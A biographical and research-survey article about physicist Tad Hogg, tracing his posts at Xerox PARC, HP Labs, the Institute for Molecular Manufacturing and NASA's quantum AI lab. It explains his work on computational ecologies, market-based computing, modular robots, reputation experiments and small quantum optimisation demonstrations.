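# Tad Hogg: career and research from Xerox PARC and HP Labs to the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing

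## What posts has Tad Hogg held, and what is his role now?

Tad Hogg is an American physicist who studies how large groups of simple units behave when each acts on local, incomplete information. The units have been computer programs, robot modules, people in markets and, in his later work, proposed robots small enough to travel in the bloodstream. He worked first at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) and then at HP Labs, the research arm of Hewlett-Packard. His last documented post is research fellow at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing (IMM) in Palo Alto, California, which he joined between April 2010 and February 2012. From 2019 to 2022 he also published from a quantum computing laboratory at NASA.

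Short biographies of Hogg list his employers but not the years, so most of the dates here come from the affiliations on his papers. These date one move to within two years and another to within about four.

### Physics degrees and Xerox PARC

Hogg has a bachelor's degree from the California Institute of Technology and a doctorate from Stanford, both in physics. Foresight Institute's *Molecular Machines*, the web page for a seminar at which he spoke, lists both degrees, as does Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Tad Hogg*, a profile on the advisory board pages of a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from new technology. The Lifeboat profile gives no year for either degree and names no doctoral adviser. The earliest paper in *Tad Hogg*, his entry in a computer science bibliography, is from the 1987 Neural Information Processing Systems conference in Denver, which gives a rough idea of when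 he finished his doctorate. He may have finished some years earlier, since a young physicist's first papers could easily have gone to journals the bibliography doesn't cover.

Hogg's first known post was on the research staff of PARC, which Xerox opened in 1970 to do long-range research in computing and physical science. His best-known work there, with the physicist Bernardo Huberman, was on computational ecologies, which are large sets of programs that compete for shared computing resources with delayed and imperfect information and no central controller. The Lifeboat Foundation also credits him with an early market-based distributed computer system and control methods for robots that can rearrange their own modules.

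Hogg was still at PARC in January 1999. A few months earlier, he had listed a PARC address on a paper he wrote for the Sixth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology.

### HP Labs

Hogg moved from PARC to HP Labs, Hewlett-Packard's central research organisation, which was also based in Palo Alto. He joined the information dynamics group under Huberman, who had made the same move. Hogg's research widened to include markets, quantum computing and molecular electronics.

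Hogg had moved from PARC to HP Labs by the time of the 11th Foresight Conference. *Interfacing to Dense Nanowire Circuits with Self-Assembled Connectors*, the abstract he and Yong Chen submitted, carries an HP Labs address and cites a 2003 *Science* article. That leaves a period of about four years in which he could have moved. A 2001 conference paper in his bibliography deals with modular self-reconfigurable robots, which was PARC work. This might suggest that he moved later in that period, but it is weak evidence because papers often appear after their authors have changed jobs.

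*Chemical Power for Microscopic Robots in Capillaries* (Hogg and Freitas, 2009) lists Hogg at Hewlett-Packard Laboratories in June 2009. He still gave the HP address in April 2010, in *Using a Model of Social Dynamics to Predict Popularity of News* (Lerman and Hogg, 2010), a paper on forecasting which stories would become popular on the news site Digg. His contact e-mail there is a personal account instead of a company one, which may mean that he was about to leave HP.

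(The dates printed on the preprints themselves can mislead. The 2009 paper has "November 12, 2018" under the authors' names, years after Hogg had left HP, presumably because the typesetting software stamps the day on which it last processed the file.)

### The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing

Since 1991 IMM has carried out and encouraged research on atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed way to build products by using machines to place atoms or molecules in exact positions. IMM says its research covers device designs, ways to develop the technology, and the technology's economic and ethical implications. The institute testified before a US Senate subcommittee in 1992. It also co-sponsored *Nanosystems*, the first textbook in the field, and the *Nanomedicine* books by its research fellow Robert Freitas.

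Hogg's work with Freitas links his HP years to his present post. The 2009 paper about chemical power lists Hogg at HP and Freitas at IMM. They had also worked with Adriano Cavalcanti and Bijan Shirinzadeh on simulation software for designing medical nanorobots, according to a news report reprinted by Lifeboat Foundation. By February 2012, both men gave IMM in Palo Alto as their address in *Acoustic Communication for Medical Nanorobots* (Hogg and Freitas, 2012). Hogg continued this line of research after changing employers, but the papers don't show whether he moved in order to do so.

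Hogg's later work from IMM had other co-authors as well. *Acoustic Power Management by Swarms of Microscopic Robots* (2021) cites a 2017 article on friction in the rotary joints of molecular machines, which he wrote with Mathew Moses and Damian Allis. By November 2013 he had also begun publishing alone from IMM. *Using Surface-Motions for Locomotion of Microscopic Robots in Viscous Fluids*, from that time, examines how a micron-sized robot might swim.

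*Chemical Power Variability among Microscopic Robots in Blood Vessels* (Hogg, 2024), dated September 10, 2024, is the latest dated evidence of his position. He is its sole author, and it lists IMM in Palo Alto as his only affiliation. The title "research fellow" comes from an undated Foresight seminar page. He probably still holds the fellowship, but this is unconfirmed because the paper is more than two years old as of December 2026. The Lifeboat profile still lists him as a researcher at Hewlett-Packard Labs, which has been wrong since early 2012 at the latest.

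### The NASA papers

Hogg's quantum computing papers from 2019 list a different affiliation, the Quantum Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (QuAIL) at NASA's Ames Research Center in Moffett Field, California. *From Ansätze to Z-gates* (2019) describes the laboratory's task as judging how quantum computers might affect the computational problems of NASA missions in the coming decades. The laboratory brings together physicists, computer scientists and mathematicians, and works with hardware builders such as Google and Rigetti.

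He first appears there in April 2019, in *Quantum-assisted associative adversarial network* (Wilson, Vandal and colleagues, 2019), which a journal published in 2021. The team used a quantum annealer, a machine that searches for low-energy states of its quantum bits, to supply the random inputs of an image-generating neural network. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the quantum and classical versions performed equally well.

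The other papers mostly concern QAOA, a quantum method for combinatorial problems that alternates two operations, one that depends on the cost of each candidate solution and one that mixes the candidates. The main theorem of *Classical symmetries and the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm* (Shaydulin, Hadfield and colleagues, 2020) implies that if swapping some of a problem's variables leaves every cost unchanged, QAOA returns solutions related by such swaps with equal probability. *Analytical Framework for Quantum Alternating Operator Ansätze* (Hadfield, Hogg and Rieffel, 2021) shows that when the method's adjustable parameters are small enough, an ordinary randomised program can simulate a single round with little error, which rules out a quantum advantage in that case.

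Hogg's name still appears with the NASA address in *A Parameter Setting Heuristic for the Quantum Alternating Operator Ansatz* (Sud, Hadfield and colleagues, November 2022) and in a December 2022 revision of the analytical framework. It is less clear what kind of post he held. People at QuAIL work under several arrangements. *Assessing and Advancing the Potential of Quantum Computing* (2024) lists some of its authors under a NASA support contract and others as employees of the contractor KBR. Hogg lists only the laboratory, while Stuart Hadfield, a frequent co-author, also lists a university research association.

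The NASA papers fall between his IMM papers of 2013 and 2024. The simplest explanation is that he held both affiliations and listed the one that fit each paper's subject.

### Ties to the Foresight Institute

The Foresight Institute dates its founding to 1986, five years before IMM's. That year its co-founder K. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, which argued that molecular machines would one day build products atom by atom. The institute held its first research conference in Palo Alto in October 1989, and since 1993 it has awarded the Feynman Prizes for progress towards this kind of manufacturing. Its interests have since broadened. Foresight Institute's *November 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports $1.5 million in AI safety grants that year and support for 43 fellows.

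IMM and Foresight are separate but closely linked. IMM helped to fund Foresight's conference series for many years, and in February 1999 they jointly proposed guidelines for the safe development of molecular nanotechnology. Roughly, Foresight brings people together and awards prizes and grants, while IMM has research fellows who write papers. Hogg's connection with this community began well before he joined IMM, as he was an author at Foresight's conferences during both of his corporate jobs.

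*Robust Self-Assembly Using Highly Designable Structures*, a paper from Hogg's time at PARC, deals with how to make a reliable whole from unreliable parts, a problem that runs through much of his work. In self-assembly, components move through many arrangements until they settle into a structure, as a protein chain does when it folds. Hogg assigns an energy *E(G, L)* to each pairing of a finished structure *G* with a set of components *L*. The more the structure violates the components' preferences about their neighbours, the higher the energy. Given enough time, the components settle into the structure with the lowest energy. The designability of a structure is the number of different component sets that end up forming it.

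In some systems, most structures arise from few component sets, while a handful arise from a great many. Hogg advises aiming for that handful, because a few wrong or defective components probably won't change the outcome. He argues that these structures should also be more stable once formed. Changing a few components slightly shifts the energy of every structure. If the gap between the lowest and second-lowest energy is wide, the same structure stays lowest after the shift. A structure that remains lowest for many component sets is therefore likely to have a wide gap, which makes it hard for outside disturbance to push the system into another arrangement.

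This is a design argument, and the paper's curves are schematic. Hogg leaves open whether the gap widens smoothly as designability rises or jumps in a phase transition, a sudden change in a whole system when one parameter passes a critical value. He means the principle to apply to groups of robots as well as to molecules, since a robot's program can specify simple rules for interacting with its neighbours instead of a fixed destination.

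In their abstract for the 11th conference, Hogg and Chen address the same concern in molecular electronics, where a few spare wires can compensate for connections that form at random.

He gave the seminar after joining IMM. He shared the programme with Ravi Pandya, a software architect at Microsoft Research, and spoke about what holds back the development of molecular machines. According to Foresight Institute's summary, he divided the work into discovering designs, controlling single machines and directing large numbers of them. Simulation and machine learning can help with designs that nobody can yet build. Controlling a single machine is hard partly because people have poor intuition for how objects move when heat constantly jostles them and the surrounding fluid stops them almost at once. For large numbers he favoured swarm behaviour, which designers can program into the robots or build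 into their shape and materials.

The seminar page introduces him as an IMM fellow and mentions no position at Foresight. His only documented ties to Foresight are as an author and speaker.

### Publications, patents and editorial boards

The Lifeboat Foundation credits Hogg with more than 100 technical articles and book chapters. The computer science bibliography lists at least 98 papers between 1987 and 2023. Both figures are probably too low. Lifeboat's profile describes him during his time at HP, so it seems to leave out his years at IMM. A computer science database is also likely to miss some of his work in physics and medicine.

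Hogg has published in an unusually wide range of venues for one researcher, including conferences on artificial intelligence through the 1990s, robotics in 2000 and 2001, and electronic commerce in 2004, as well as the World Wide Web conference in 2010 and 2017. He kept publishing on web content and crowdsourcing well after he left HP, so his move to IMM did not end his interest in human groups.

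Lifeboat Foundation also lists 13 of his patents. Several cover market-based control of "smart matter", material with many embedded sensors, processors and actuators that respond locally. Others cover nanoscale circuits with random connections, a self-reconfigurable robot, a method for estimating hidden demand for goods, and games that use quantum entanglement. He has served on the editorial boards of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, the *International Journal of Modern Physics* and *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*.

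## What did Hogg and Bernardo Huberman find out about large groups of programs?

At PARC, Hogg and Huberman studied large collections of programs roughly as a physicist studies a gas, looking at average behavior rather than at what each program was doing. They found that a collection's overall behavior can change abruptly, and that out-of-date information can make it oscillate or become chaotic even when every program chooses sensibly. They also found that a mix of different programs can be stable when a uniform group is not.

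### The 1987 paper on phase transitions

Huberman and Hogg published "Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Systems" in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1987. Luu (2017) explains in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence* that the paper's model starts with one process (a running program) that sets off others, each of which may set off more, forming a tree. The key parameter is *z*, the average number of new processes that each one sets off.

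On average there are *z* processes one step from the start, *z*² at two steps, and so on. If *z* is below 1, the average size of the whole tree is 1 + *z* + *z*² + … = 1/(1 − *z*), which is 2 processes when *z* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. At *z* = 1 the sum has no limit. A small change in how strongly the processes affect one another can therefore turn a local disturbance into one that spreads without end.

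Huberman and Hogg applied this to heuristic search, in which a program looks for a goal in a tree of choices and uses a rule of thumb to discard unpromising branches. Suppose each choice has *b* branches and the rule fails to discard a wrong one with probability *p*. The search then behaves like a tree with *z* = *bp*, and the program examines on average (2 − *z* − *p*)/(2(1 − *z*)) nodes for each level it descends. With ten branches per choice, that is about 1.5 nodes per level at a failure rate of 5%, 5 at 9%, and 46 at 9.9%. Above 10%, the search time grows exponentially with depth instead of linearly. At 11%, one wrong branch 100 levels deep contains about 150,000 nodes on average, compared with 10 at 9%.

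The threshold is sharp only in an infinite tree, and the change is more gradual when depth is limited. In the model, the rule of thumb also fails at the same rate everywhere, which rarely happens in real search problems. Luu finds the result not too surprising, because the model resembles others that physicists already knew to have phase transitions, such as random graphs. That seems fair about the mathematics, but tests on a small system may still give no warning of what a larger one will do.

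Hogg later extended this research with Colin Williams to constraint problems, in which a program must assign values to many variables without breaking any restrictions. Prosser (1996), in *An empirical study of phase transitions in binary constraint satisfaction problems*, generated such problems at random and found a critical tightness of the restrictions at which the problems changed from soluble to insoluble and became much harder. The phase transition therefore appears in experiments on actual problems as well as in an idealised tree.

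### The computational ecology model

In the 1987 model, processes only triggered one another. The following year, Huberman and Hogg turned to programs that make choices. Computer networks were growing, and Huberman wrote in a short article, *The Ecology of Computation*, that they "seldom offer centralized scheduling and resource allocation". In 1988 he edited a book with the same title, and his chapter with Hogg, *The Behavior of Computational Ecologies* (Huberman and Hogg, 1988), introduced their model of how programs divide themselves among resources without central control.

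The clearest restatement comes from a later PARC paper, by Youssefmir and Huberman, *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*. In its simplest version, many agents choose between two resources, which could be two computers. It works as follows:

- Each resource gives its users a payoff, *G*₁ or *G*₂, which depends on the fraction of agents using it. Crowding usually lowers the payoff, but a resource can also become more useful as others join.
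- Agents reconsider their choices at random moments, at an average rate α.
- An agent doesn't know the payoffs exactly. Its estimates scatter around the true values with standard deviation σ.
- Its information is also old. It describes how the agents were divided a time τ ago.
- The agent picks whichever resource has the higher estimate.

Let *f* be the fraction of agents using resource 1, and let ρ be the probability that an agent picks resource 1 when it reconsiders. Then

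df/dt = α(ρ − f), where ρ = ½[1 + erf((G₁ − G₂)/2σ)].

The error function, erf, is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. It makes ρ one half when the payoffs are equal, and close to 1 when resource 1 is clearly better. In the first equation, agents arrive at resource 1 at the rate αρ and leave it at the rate α*f*. The model includes delay because ρ depends on the value of *f* at the earlier time *t* − τ.

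The equation gives the average behaviour of a very large population and ignores random fluctuations. Kephart and colleagues found in 1989 that it agreed with simulations, according to *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013).

### A worked example

Youssefmir and Huberman use *G*₁ = 4 + 7*f* − 5.333*f*² for the first resource and *G*₂ = 7 − 3*f*₂ for the second, where *f*₂ = 1 − *f* is the fraction of agents using the second resource. They set σ to 0.25 and α to 1, which makes the unit of time the average wait between an agent's decisions.

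The payoffs are equal, at 6.25, when three quarters of the agents use resource 1. With perfect and immediate information, the agents would settle at this division, which also happens to give the group its highest average payoff. Uncertainty moves the settling point to about *f* = 0.70, because some agents misjudge which resource is better. The table shows how agents respond to different values of *f*.

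| Fraction the agents believe is using resource 1 | Payoff of resource 1 | Payoff of resource 2 | Chance of picking resource 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 6.17 | 5.50 | 97% |
| 0.7 | 6.29 | 6.10 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 5.98 | 6.70 | 2% |

Now suppose the information is old. The agents see an even split, and nearly all that reconsider pick resource 1. Its use passes 0.70, but agents keep joining because their figures still show the even split. When the crowding appears in the figures, almost all that reconsider leave, and agents keep leaving long after the crowd has gone.

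The delay needed for this to happen can be calculated from the equation close to the settling point, which reduces to dx/dt = −x(t) − 3.41x(t − τ), where *x* is the distance from that point and τ is the delay. The second term is the reaction to old information. Since 3.41 is greater than 1, the reaction is strong enough to overshoot if it comes late. A steady oscillation of frequency ω needs cos ωτ = −1/3.41 and ω = √(3.41² − 1), which gives a critical delay of about 0.57 decision intervals. With a shorter delay, disturbances die away, though above about 0.1 they do so through shrinking oscillations. With a longer delay, resource use never settles.

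Youssefmir and Huberman solved the full equations and found that a delay of 5 makes the system chaotic. The swings then follow no repeating pattern, although the equation contains no randomness. One can't tell from the simplified equation at what delay between 0.57 and 5 regular cycles give way to chaos. The shape of the payoffs contributes to the chaos. Resource 1 becomes more attractive as the first users join and less attractive once it is crowded, so the next swing depends on how far the last one went.

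Greater uncertainty can make the system more stable. If σ is 1 instead of 0.25, the 3.41 in the simplified equation falls to about 0.70. Since that is below 1, small disturbances die away whatever the delay. The agents' estimates are so rough that the agents no longer all move in the same direction. However, the system settles at a worse point, about *f* = 0.62, where the average payoff is 6.13 instead of the best possible 6.25.

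### Rewards that control chaos

In *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991), Hogg and Huberman proposed a better way to prevent chaos than the crude method of making every agent less accurate. Their reward procedure increases the share of agents using effective strategies. This turns a nearly uniform population into a diverse one, and the chaos gives way in stages to a stable division. They also calculated the minimum diversity the system needs.

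In Youssefmir and Huberman's version, a strategy can be a way of using information, such as acting on data of a certain age. Agents reconsider their strategies at a rate γ, separately from their choice of resource. The probability of adopting a strategy equals the share of the total payoff that its users currently earn. If a tenth of the agents use a strategy and earn 12% of the payoff, 12% of the agents who reconsider will adopt it, so its share grows. No agent needs to understand the whole system or know in advance which strategy is best.

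They tested this with the payoffs above and 100 strategies, whose delays were evenly spaced from 5 to 45. At the start, 99% of the agents used the shortest delay, and the system was chaotic. Once agents could switch strategies, the swings in the use of the two resources died away.

Every one of those delays is far above the critical value of 0.57, so a population with only one of them would be unstable. The mixture is stable, even though the agents' information is no fresher, because agents with different delays react to different moments in the past and their mistakes partly cancel.

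The stability is not permanent. When Youssefmir and Huberman simulated 5,000 individual agents, they saw long calm periods broken by sudden bursts of instability. Many different mixtures of strategies can keep the system steady, and agents keep switching strategies even during calm periods. The mixture therefore drifts at random and occasionally becomes unstable. The reward procedure then brings the system back to stability, usually with a different mixture.

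In a smaller test, with 2,000 agents and three strategies, faster switching ended the bursts sooner but also made them more frequent, so a designer has to choose between frequent short disturbances and rare long ones. Youssefmir and Huberman speculated that the same drift might explain why volatile days cluster in stock markets.

In this much simplified model, agents can switch resources instantly and without overhead, and all are equally uncertain. The reward procedure also requires agents to learn how well each strategy is doing, for instance by watching a few others or keeping records, but the model leaves out the effort this takes. These assumptions matter most for real computers, where moving a half-finished job can involve heavy overhead or be impossible.

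In this example, the division where selfish agents settle is also the best one for the group, but a stable division isn't always a good one. In a public-goods problem, everyone benefits from a common good whether or not they contribute to it. Hogg (1995), in *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems*, showed that agents facing such a problem can fail to sustain cooperation even when a designer builds the whole system for a single purpose. Conflicting incentives are the familiar cause, but Hogg found that limited information can also cause this failure.

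### Spawn, a market for idle computers

The ecology model left open how real programs should compete for real machines. Two other contributors to Huberman's 1988 book, Foresight Institute co-founder K. Eric Drexler and Mark Miller of PARC, had already worked out one answer on paper. In *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, Drexler and Miller (1988) proposed that programs buy processor time at auction, mainly within a single computer.

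The Spawn system sold time on a network of ordinary Unix workstations when their owners weren't using them. *Spawn* (1992) describes it as the first working distributed computational economy. Waldspurger and Hogg wrote the paper with Huberman, Jeffrey Kephart and Scott Stornetta, and all five had worked in PARC's Dynamics of Computation Group.

Each idle workstation auctioned its next slice of time, typically 60 seconds. The bids were sealed, and the highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid. This rule gives a program good reason to bid what the time is worth to it. A sole bidder got the time for free. A program that was already running could stay on if it paid the going price, but if its money ran out, Spawn shut it down. Programs could not move to another machine.

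A large job received money at a steady rate and passed it down to its subtasks, which could divide the money but not create any. The job spread to more machines when prices were low, because its subtasks could afford to start more copies of themselves, and shrank when prices rose. Funding thus worked as a kind of priority, though it bought a share of the machines rather than an absolute right to go first.

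Waldspurger and colleagues tested Spawn mainly with Monte Carlo simulations, which split easily into parts because they average the results of many independent random trials. On one to nine machines, Spawn completed about 90% of the work that the same machines could have done without it. Much of the loss came from keeping detailed logs and loading programs from a single file server.

Jobs received computing time roughly in proportion to their funding. In a simulated network of 64 machines, three jobs with funding in the ratio 3:2:1 received time in the ratio 2.95:1.77:1. The match was less exact when funding varied more. On 36 simulated machines, funding of 10:5:1 produced time in the ratio 12.11:4.68:1. On six real machines, a new job with 70% of the total funding received about 60% of the computing time.

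Prices also matched expectations closely. Six machines sharing an income of $0.06 per second should each charge $0.01, and the measured average was $0.0098, with fluctuations of about 13%. Even this very small market had a recognisable price. When a third job doubled the total funding, the price doubled within a few rounds of auctions.

Spawn performed worse in larger networks where each machine communicated only with its four neighbours. Well-funded tasks tended to start near one another, so prices were higher in some parts of the network than in others. Managers could remove this difference by funding only the subtasks on the cheapest machines, but the machines' earnings still took longer to even out as the network grew.

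The auctions also caused instability. When three bidders gained $1, $2 and $3 per round, the price of a single machine averaged $6 but swung between $3 and $8. Waldspurger and colleagues concluded that it might be better to drop the auction and divide a machine's time in proportion to funding, which gives the same average result without the swings.

Spawn showed that a market can share out computing time without a central controller, at least for jobs that split easily. But it had no protection against cheats or forged money, and it did not restore a job after a machine failed. The tests also did not vary the age of the agents' information, so they can't confirm the ecology model's predictions about delay.

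### Smart matter and modular robots

Hogg and his colleagues next applied these ideas to physical objects. In *Power Markets for Controlling Smart Matter* (1997), Guenther, Hogg and Huberman used a market to hold a physical system near an unstable configuration. This is harder than sharing computers because an unstable object, like a stick balanced on end, moves further from its position unless something keeps correcting it. The agents were controllers embedded in the material, and the market governed their use of power.

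Hogg's work on modular robots did not use money to coordinate the modules. The robot, PARC's Proteo, was made of identical twelve-sided modules that changed its shape by rolling over one another. Planning a path for every module quickly becomes intractable as their number grows, and the right final shape may not be known in advance. In their 2000 paper *Multiagent Control of Self-reconfigurable Robots*, Bojinov, Casal and Hogg instead gave each module a few simple rules and let it communicate only with the modules it touched.

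The modules found their way using a number called "scent". A seed, which was a module that attracted others, set its number to zero. Every other module took the lowest number among its neighbours and added one, so each number roughly matched the module's distance from the seed. Free modules moved towards lower numbers. To build a chain, a seed waited for a module to arrive on a chosen side, made it the new seed and stayed in place.

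Similar rules produced branching limbs. In another test, the modules formed a table that had to support a shifting weight. Points under the table could start a new leg under a high load and drop one under a low load. When Bojinov and colleagues moved the weight from left to right, most of the legs on the left broke up and new ones grew on the right, although no module had a plan of the table.

Delay arose here as well, since a scent takes time to pass between modules, which may move in the meantime. It did little harm because the scents travelled much faster than the robot changed shape. In the worked example too, the effect of delay depended on how old the information was compared with how quickly the agents acted on it.

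All of these robot results come from simulations, most of them with no more than a few hundred modules. The simulated modules never broke down, had accurate sensors and faced no limits on power or strength. The only physical version of Proteo at the time had to be moved by hand. Hogg later studied the same kind of local control for swarms of much smaller robots in the body.

Hogg has made no known public statement on AI safety or alignment.

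## What did Hogg study at HP Labs?

At HP Labs, Hogg moved from studying markets of computer programs to studying markets of people. In laboratory experiments, he and his colleagues found that traders benefit more from a market when they can see more about past conduct. He also took part in the first run of an adiabatic optimisation algorithm on quantum hardware, tested whether ordinary people could play quantum games, and worked on circuits too small to wire exactly.

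### Reputation in laboratory markets

Hogg's main partner in this research was Kay-Yut Chen, an experimental economist at HP. Chen tested business ideas on paid volunteers before the company adopted them. According to Scientific American's *Experiments at Work*, his experiments showed that a proposed incentive programme would backfire, and HP dropped it. Chen and Hogg (2007), in *Experiments with Probabilistic Quantum Auctions*, describe the usual format, in which about a dozen people make decisions for a few hours and earn real money according to their profits.

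A buyer who pays a stranger in advance has to trust the stranger to deliver. If too many sellers cheat, buyers stay away and both sides lose trades that would have benefited them. Reputation mechanisms are rules for collecting and showing traders' past conduct. They give people a reason to keep their word, because cheating today loses them business later.

Chen, Hogg and Wozny (2004), in *Experimental Study of Market Reputation Mechanisms*, compared three versions in the laboratory. Players traded in a double auction, where both buyers and sellers name prices, and they could break a contract after agreeing to it. Google Talks' *Laboratory Experiments with Reputation Mechanisms For Electronic Commerce* (2012), a summary of a lecture on the HP experiments, describes what the players saw:

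- **Low information:** only the history of their own dealings.
- **High information:** their own history plus verified figures for the whole group.
- **Self-reporting:** their own history plus combined scores that players had given one another, much as on eBay.

Players adjusted their behaviour to the mechanism, and more information helped them capture more of the possible gains from trade. Self-reported scores worked nearly as well as verified records, even though they contained biased errors. This is useful for real websites, which can collect ratings far more easily than they can check deliveries.

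Players kept fewer contracts towards the end of a session, when a good reputation had little future value. They also sometimes broke a contract to retaliate. Trading volume was higher when fewer contracts were kept, which simple economic models don't fully explain. Efficiency was highest when players kept most of their contracts, perhaps partly because many of the broken contracts were for trades that an efficient market wouldn't have produced.

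Another laboratory study from about the same time supports the main result. *How Effective are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* compared a market with online feedback, a market without it, and a market in which the same partners met repeatedly. Feedback made trading substantially more efficient, but it had a public-goods problem that repeated partnerships did not have. A trader who behaves well towards a stranger helps to sustain trust throughout the market but gets only part of the benefit.

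Ratings are also open to fraud, since friends can praise one another and a trader can invent customers. *System and method for reputation rating* (2006), a US patent application filed in 2004 and later abandoned, proposes to weight each rating by the rater's place in an online social network. A buyer could ignore ratings from a seller's friends or give more weight to those from the buyer's own friends. The laboratory experiments involved small groups over a few hours, so they provide little evidence about organised fraud.

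### How stories became popular on Digg

Hogg and Kristina Lerman, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, studied another kind of rating, the votes on the news site Digg, where users submitted stories and voted for the ones they liked. Their paper *Stochastic Models of User-Contributory Web Sites* (2009) explains how the site's design affected the votes. A new story went onto a list of upcoming stories, and Digg removed it after 24 hours unless it had been promoted to the front page. Each vote also made the story visible to the voter's fans, the users who followed that person's activity.

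A story could collect votes because it was good or because many people happened to see it. To separate these two effects, Lerman and Hogg modeled each user as moving at random between a few states, such as following a link, voting on a story or befriending someone. Averaging over many users gives an equation for how a story's votes grow. The computational ecology model also works with averages.

In *Using Stochastic Models to Describe and Predict Social Dynamics of Web Users* (2010), Lerman and Hogg could estimate a story's inherent appeal from its early votes and then predict its eventual popularity. Ten votes from the submitter's fans, who could find the story easily, indicate a different level of appeal than ten votes from strangers. The predictions improved when the model allowed for differences in the voters' interests.

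The model depends on the details of one website. A site with different rules for showing stories would need different equations, though the same method could produce them. Hogg and Lerman also collected the data for their 2009 paper over only a few days in May 2006, and deliberately sampled more of the promoted stories.

### Optimisation on three quantum bits

Hogg became interested in quantum computing through his work on constraint problems, and by 1997 he had published on using quantum computers to solve them. One of his search methods became known as Hogg's algorithm. *Experimental implementation of local adiabatic evolution algorithms* lists it alongside the better-known quantum algorithms of Grover and Shor.

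In 2003 he helped test a newer idea, adiabatic optimisation. The method starts with a quantum system in a state that is easy to prepare. The experimenter then slowly changes the forces on the system until its energy levels represent the scores of all possible answers to a problem. If the change is slow enough, the system ends in the state that represents the best answer. The time needed grows roughly as 1/*g*², where *g* is the smallest energy gap between the state the system should stay in and the next one, so a gap ten times smaller requires a run about a hundred times longer.

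*Experimental implementation of an adiabatic quantum optimization algorithm* reported the first laboratory demonstration of such an algorithm. Matthias Steffen and Isaac Chuang of MIT wrote it with Wim van Dam and Hogg of HP Labs and Greg Breyta of IBM. They chose Max-Cut, the problem of splitting the nodes of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight.

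Their network had three nodes, with one quantum bit, or qubit, for each. A node's value, 0 or 1, gave its group. The link between nodes 1 and 2 had weight 2, the link between 1 and 3 had weight 1, and the link between 2 and 3 had weight 3. Each node in group 1 earned a further 2 points, because otherwise swapping the two groups would leave the score unchanged and every solution would have an equally good mirror image. The scores were:

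| Arrangement | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 6 |

The best arrangement is 101, which scores 4 points for its two nodes in group 1 and 5 for the links between the groups. Steffen and colleagues chose the weights partly to mislead a greedy search, which starts at random and repeatedly moves whichever single node raises the score most. Such a search gets stuck at 110 half the time.

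The team used nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) to control three qubits, which were the nuclei of a hydrogen, a fluorine and a carbon atom in one kind of molecule. The forces between these nuclei are fixed, so instead of adjusting them directly, the team alternated two operations. They gradually shortened the first, which belonged to the simple starting system, and lengthened the second, which represented the problem. Radio pulses flipped individual nuclei partway through, so that the forces partly cancelled and averaged out to the chosen weights.

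The answer 101 stood out in runs of 59, 115 and 374 milliseconds. The measured error was smallest at about 226 milliseconds, or some 60 steps, although in theory a longer run should always do better. In longer runs, the qubits lost too much of their quantum state to their surroundings, a process called decoherence. A simple model of decoherence predicted the best run time well.

The experiment involved only eight arrangements, few enough to check by hand, so it couldn't show whether the method is faster than an ordinary computer. That depends on how quickly the energy gap shrinks as problems grow. Steffen and colleagues hoped that NMR machines with several tens of qubits would help answer this question. However, *Quantum games* (2018), a review that covers several kinds of quantum hardware, reports no promising way to scale NMR up and notes doubts about whether its qubits are really entangled.

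The algorithm remained in use longer than the hardware. *Possible implementation of adiabatic quantum algorithm with superconducting flux qubits* soon transferred the three-qubit problem to a design for superconducting circuits, the technology that commercial quantum annealers now use. *Benchmarking a heuristic Floquet adiabatic algorithm for the Max-Cut problem* (2024) calls the adiabatic algorithm a workhorse of quantum computing and studies a version with a fixed time step, whereas the standard method would keep shrinking the step. Steffen and colleagues had also used a fixed time step and noted, citing Hogg, that a short run can often find the answer even when the theory no longer guarantees it. Max-Cut also remains a standard test, and *AppQSim* (2025) includes it in a set of benchmarks for quantum computers.

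### People playing quantum games

Chen and Hogg also asked whether a few qubits could improve the rules of a market or a game. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the quantum version, each player receives one of a pair of entangled qubits and chooses an operation to perform on it. The result of the final measurement depends on both operations together, which changes the players' incentives and can make a better outcome possible without anyone to enforce it.

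*How Well Do People Play a Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma?* (2006) tested this on people, with an ordinary computer simulating the physics. Even without formal training in quantum mechanics, the players earned nearly as much as game theory predicts. However, they did not use the predicted strategies, which require each player to choose at random among several moves with particular probabilities. The theory still fitted the quantum game more closely than the ordinary one, in which people often cooperate although the theory predicts that they will defect.

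In the later auction experiments, Chen and Hogg used a more detailed design in which bidders express their bids as quantum states and an adiabatic search finds the winner. Its main attraction is privacy, since the measurement that reveals the winner destroys the losing bids. With encryption, someone who later obtains the key can still read them.

Players bid in groups of three for an item whose value to each of them was a random number from 0 to 100. Besides a bid, each player entered two numbers, *x* and *y*, between 0 and 12, which secretly determined a quantum operation. If everyone chose *x* = 0 and *y* = 3, the highest bid always won. But with the standard search, a player could switch to *x* = 6 and have a high chance of winning with a low bid. If all three did so, nobody won. A modified search, which Chen and Hogg called "permuted", removed the incentive to switch.

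Twelve Stanford students took part in each of two sessions, and six HP Labs physicists took part in another. Each session included 30 to 40 rounds of each auction type tested, and players had about 90 seconds per decision. The permuted search did better than the standard one, as game theory had predicted, but a conventional sealed-bid auction did better than both. Chen and Hogg concluded that a quantum auction would be worthwhile only in more complicated cases, such as when bidders need to keep their bids private over a series of related sales.

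The permuted auctions always came after the standard ones, so practice may explain some of their advantage. Practice can't explain why the conventional auction did best, because that auction came first.

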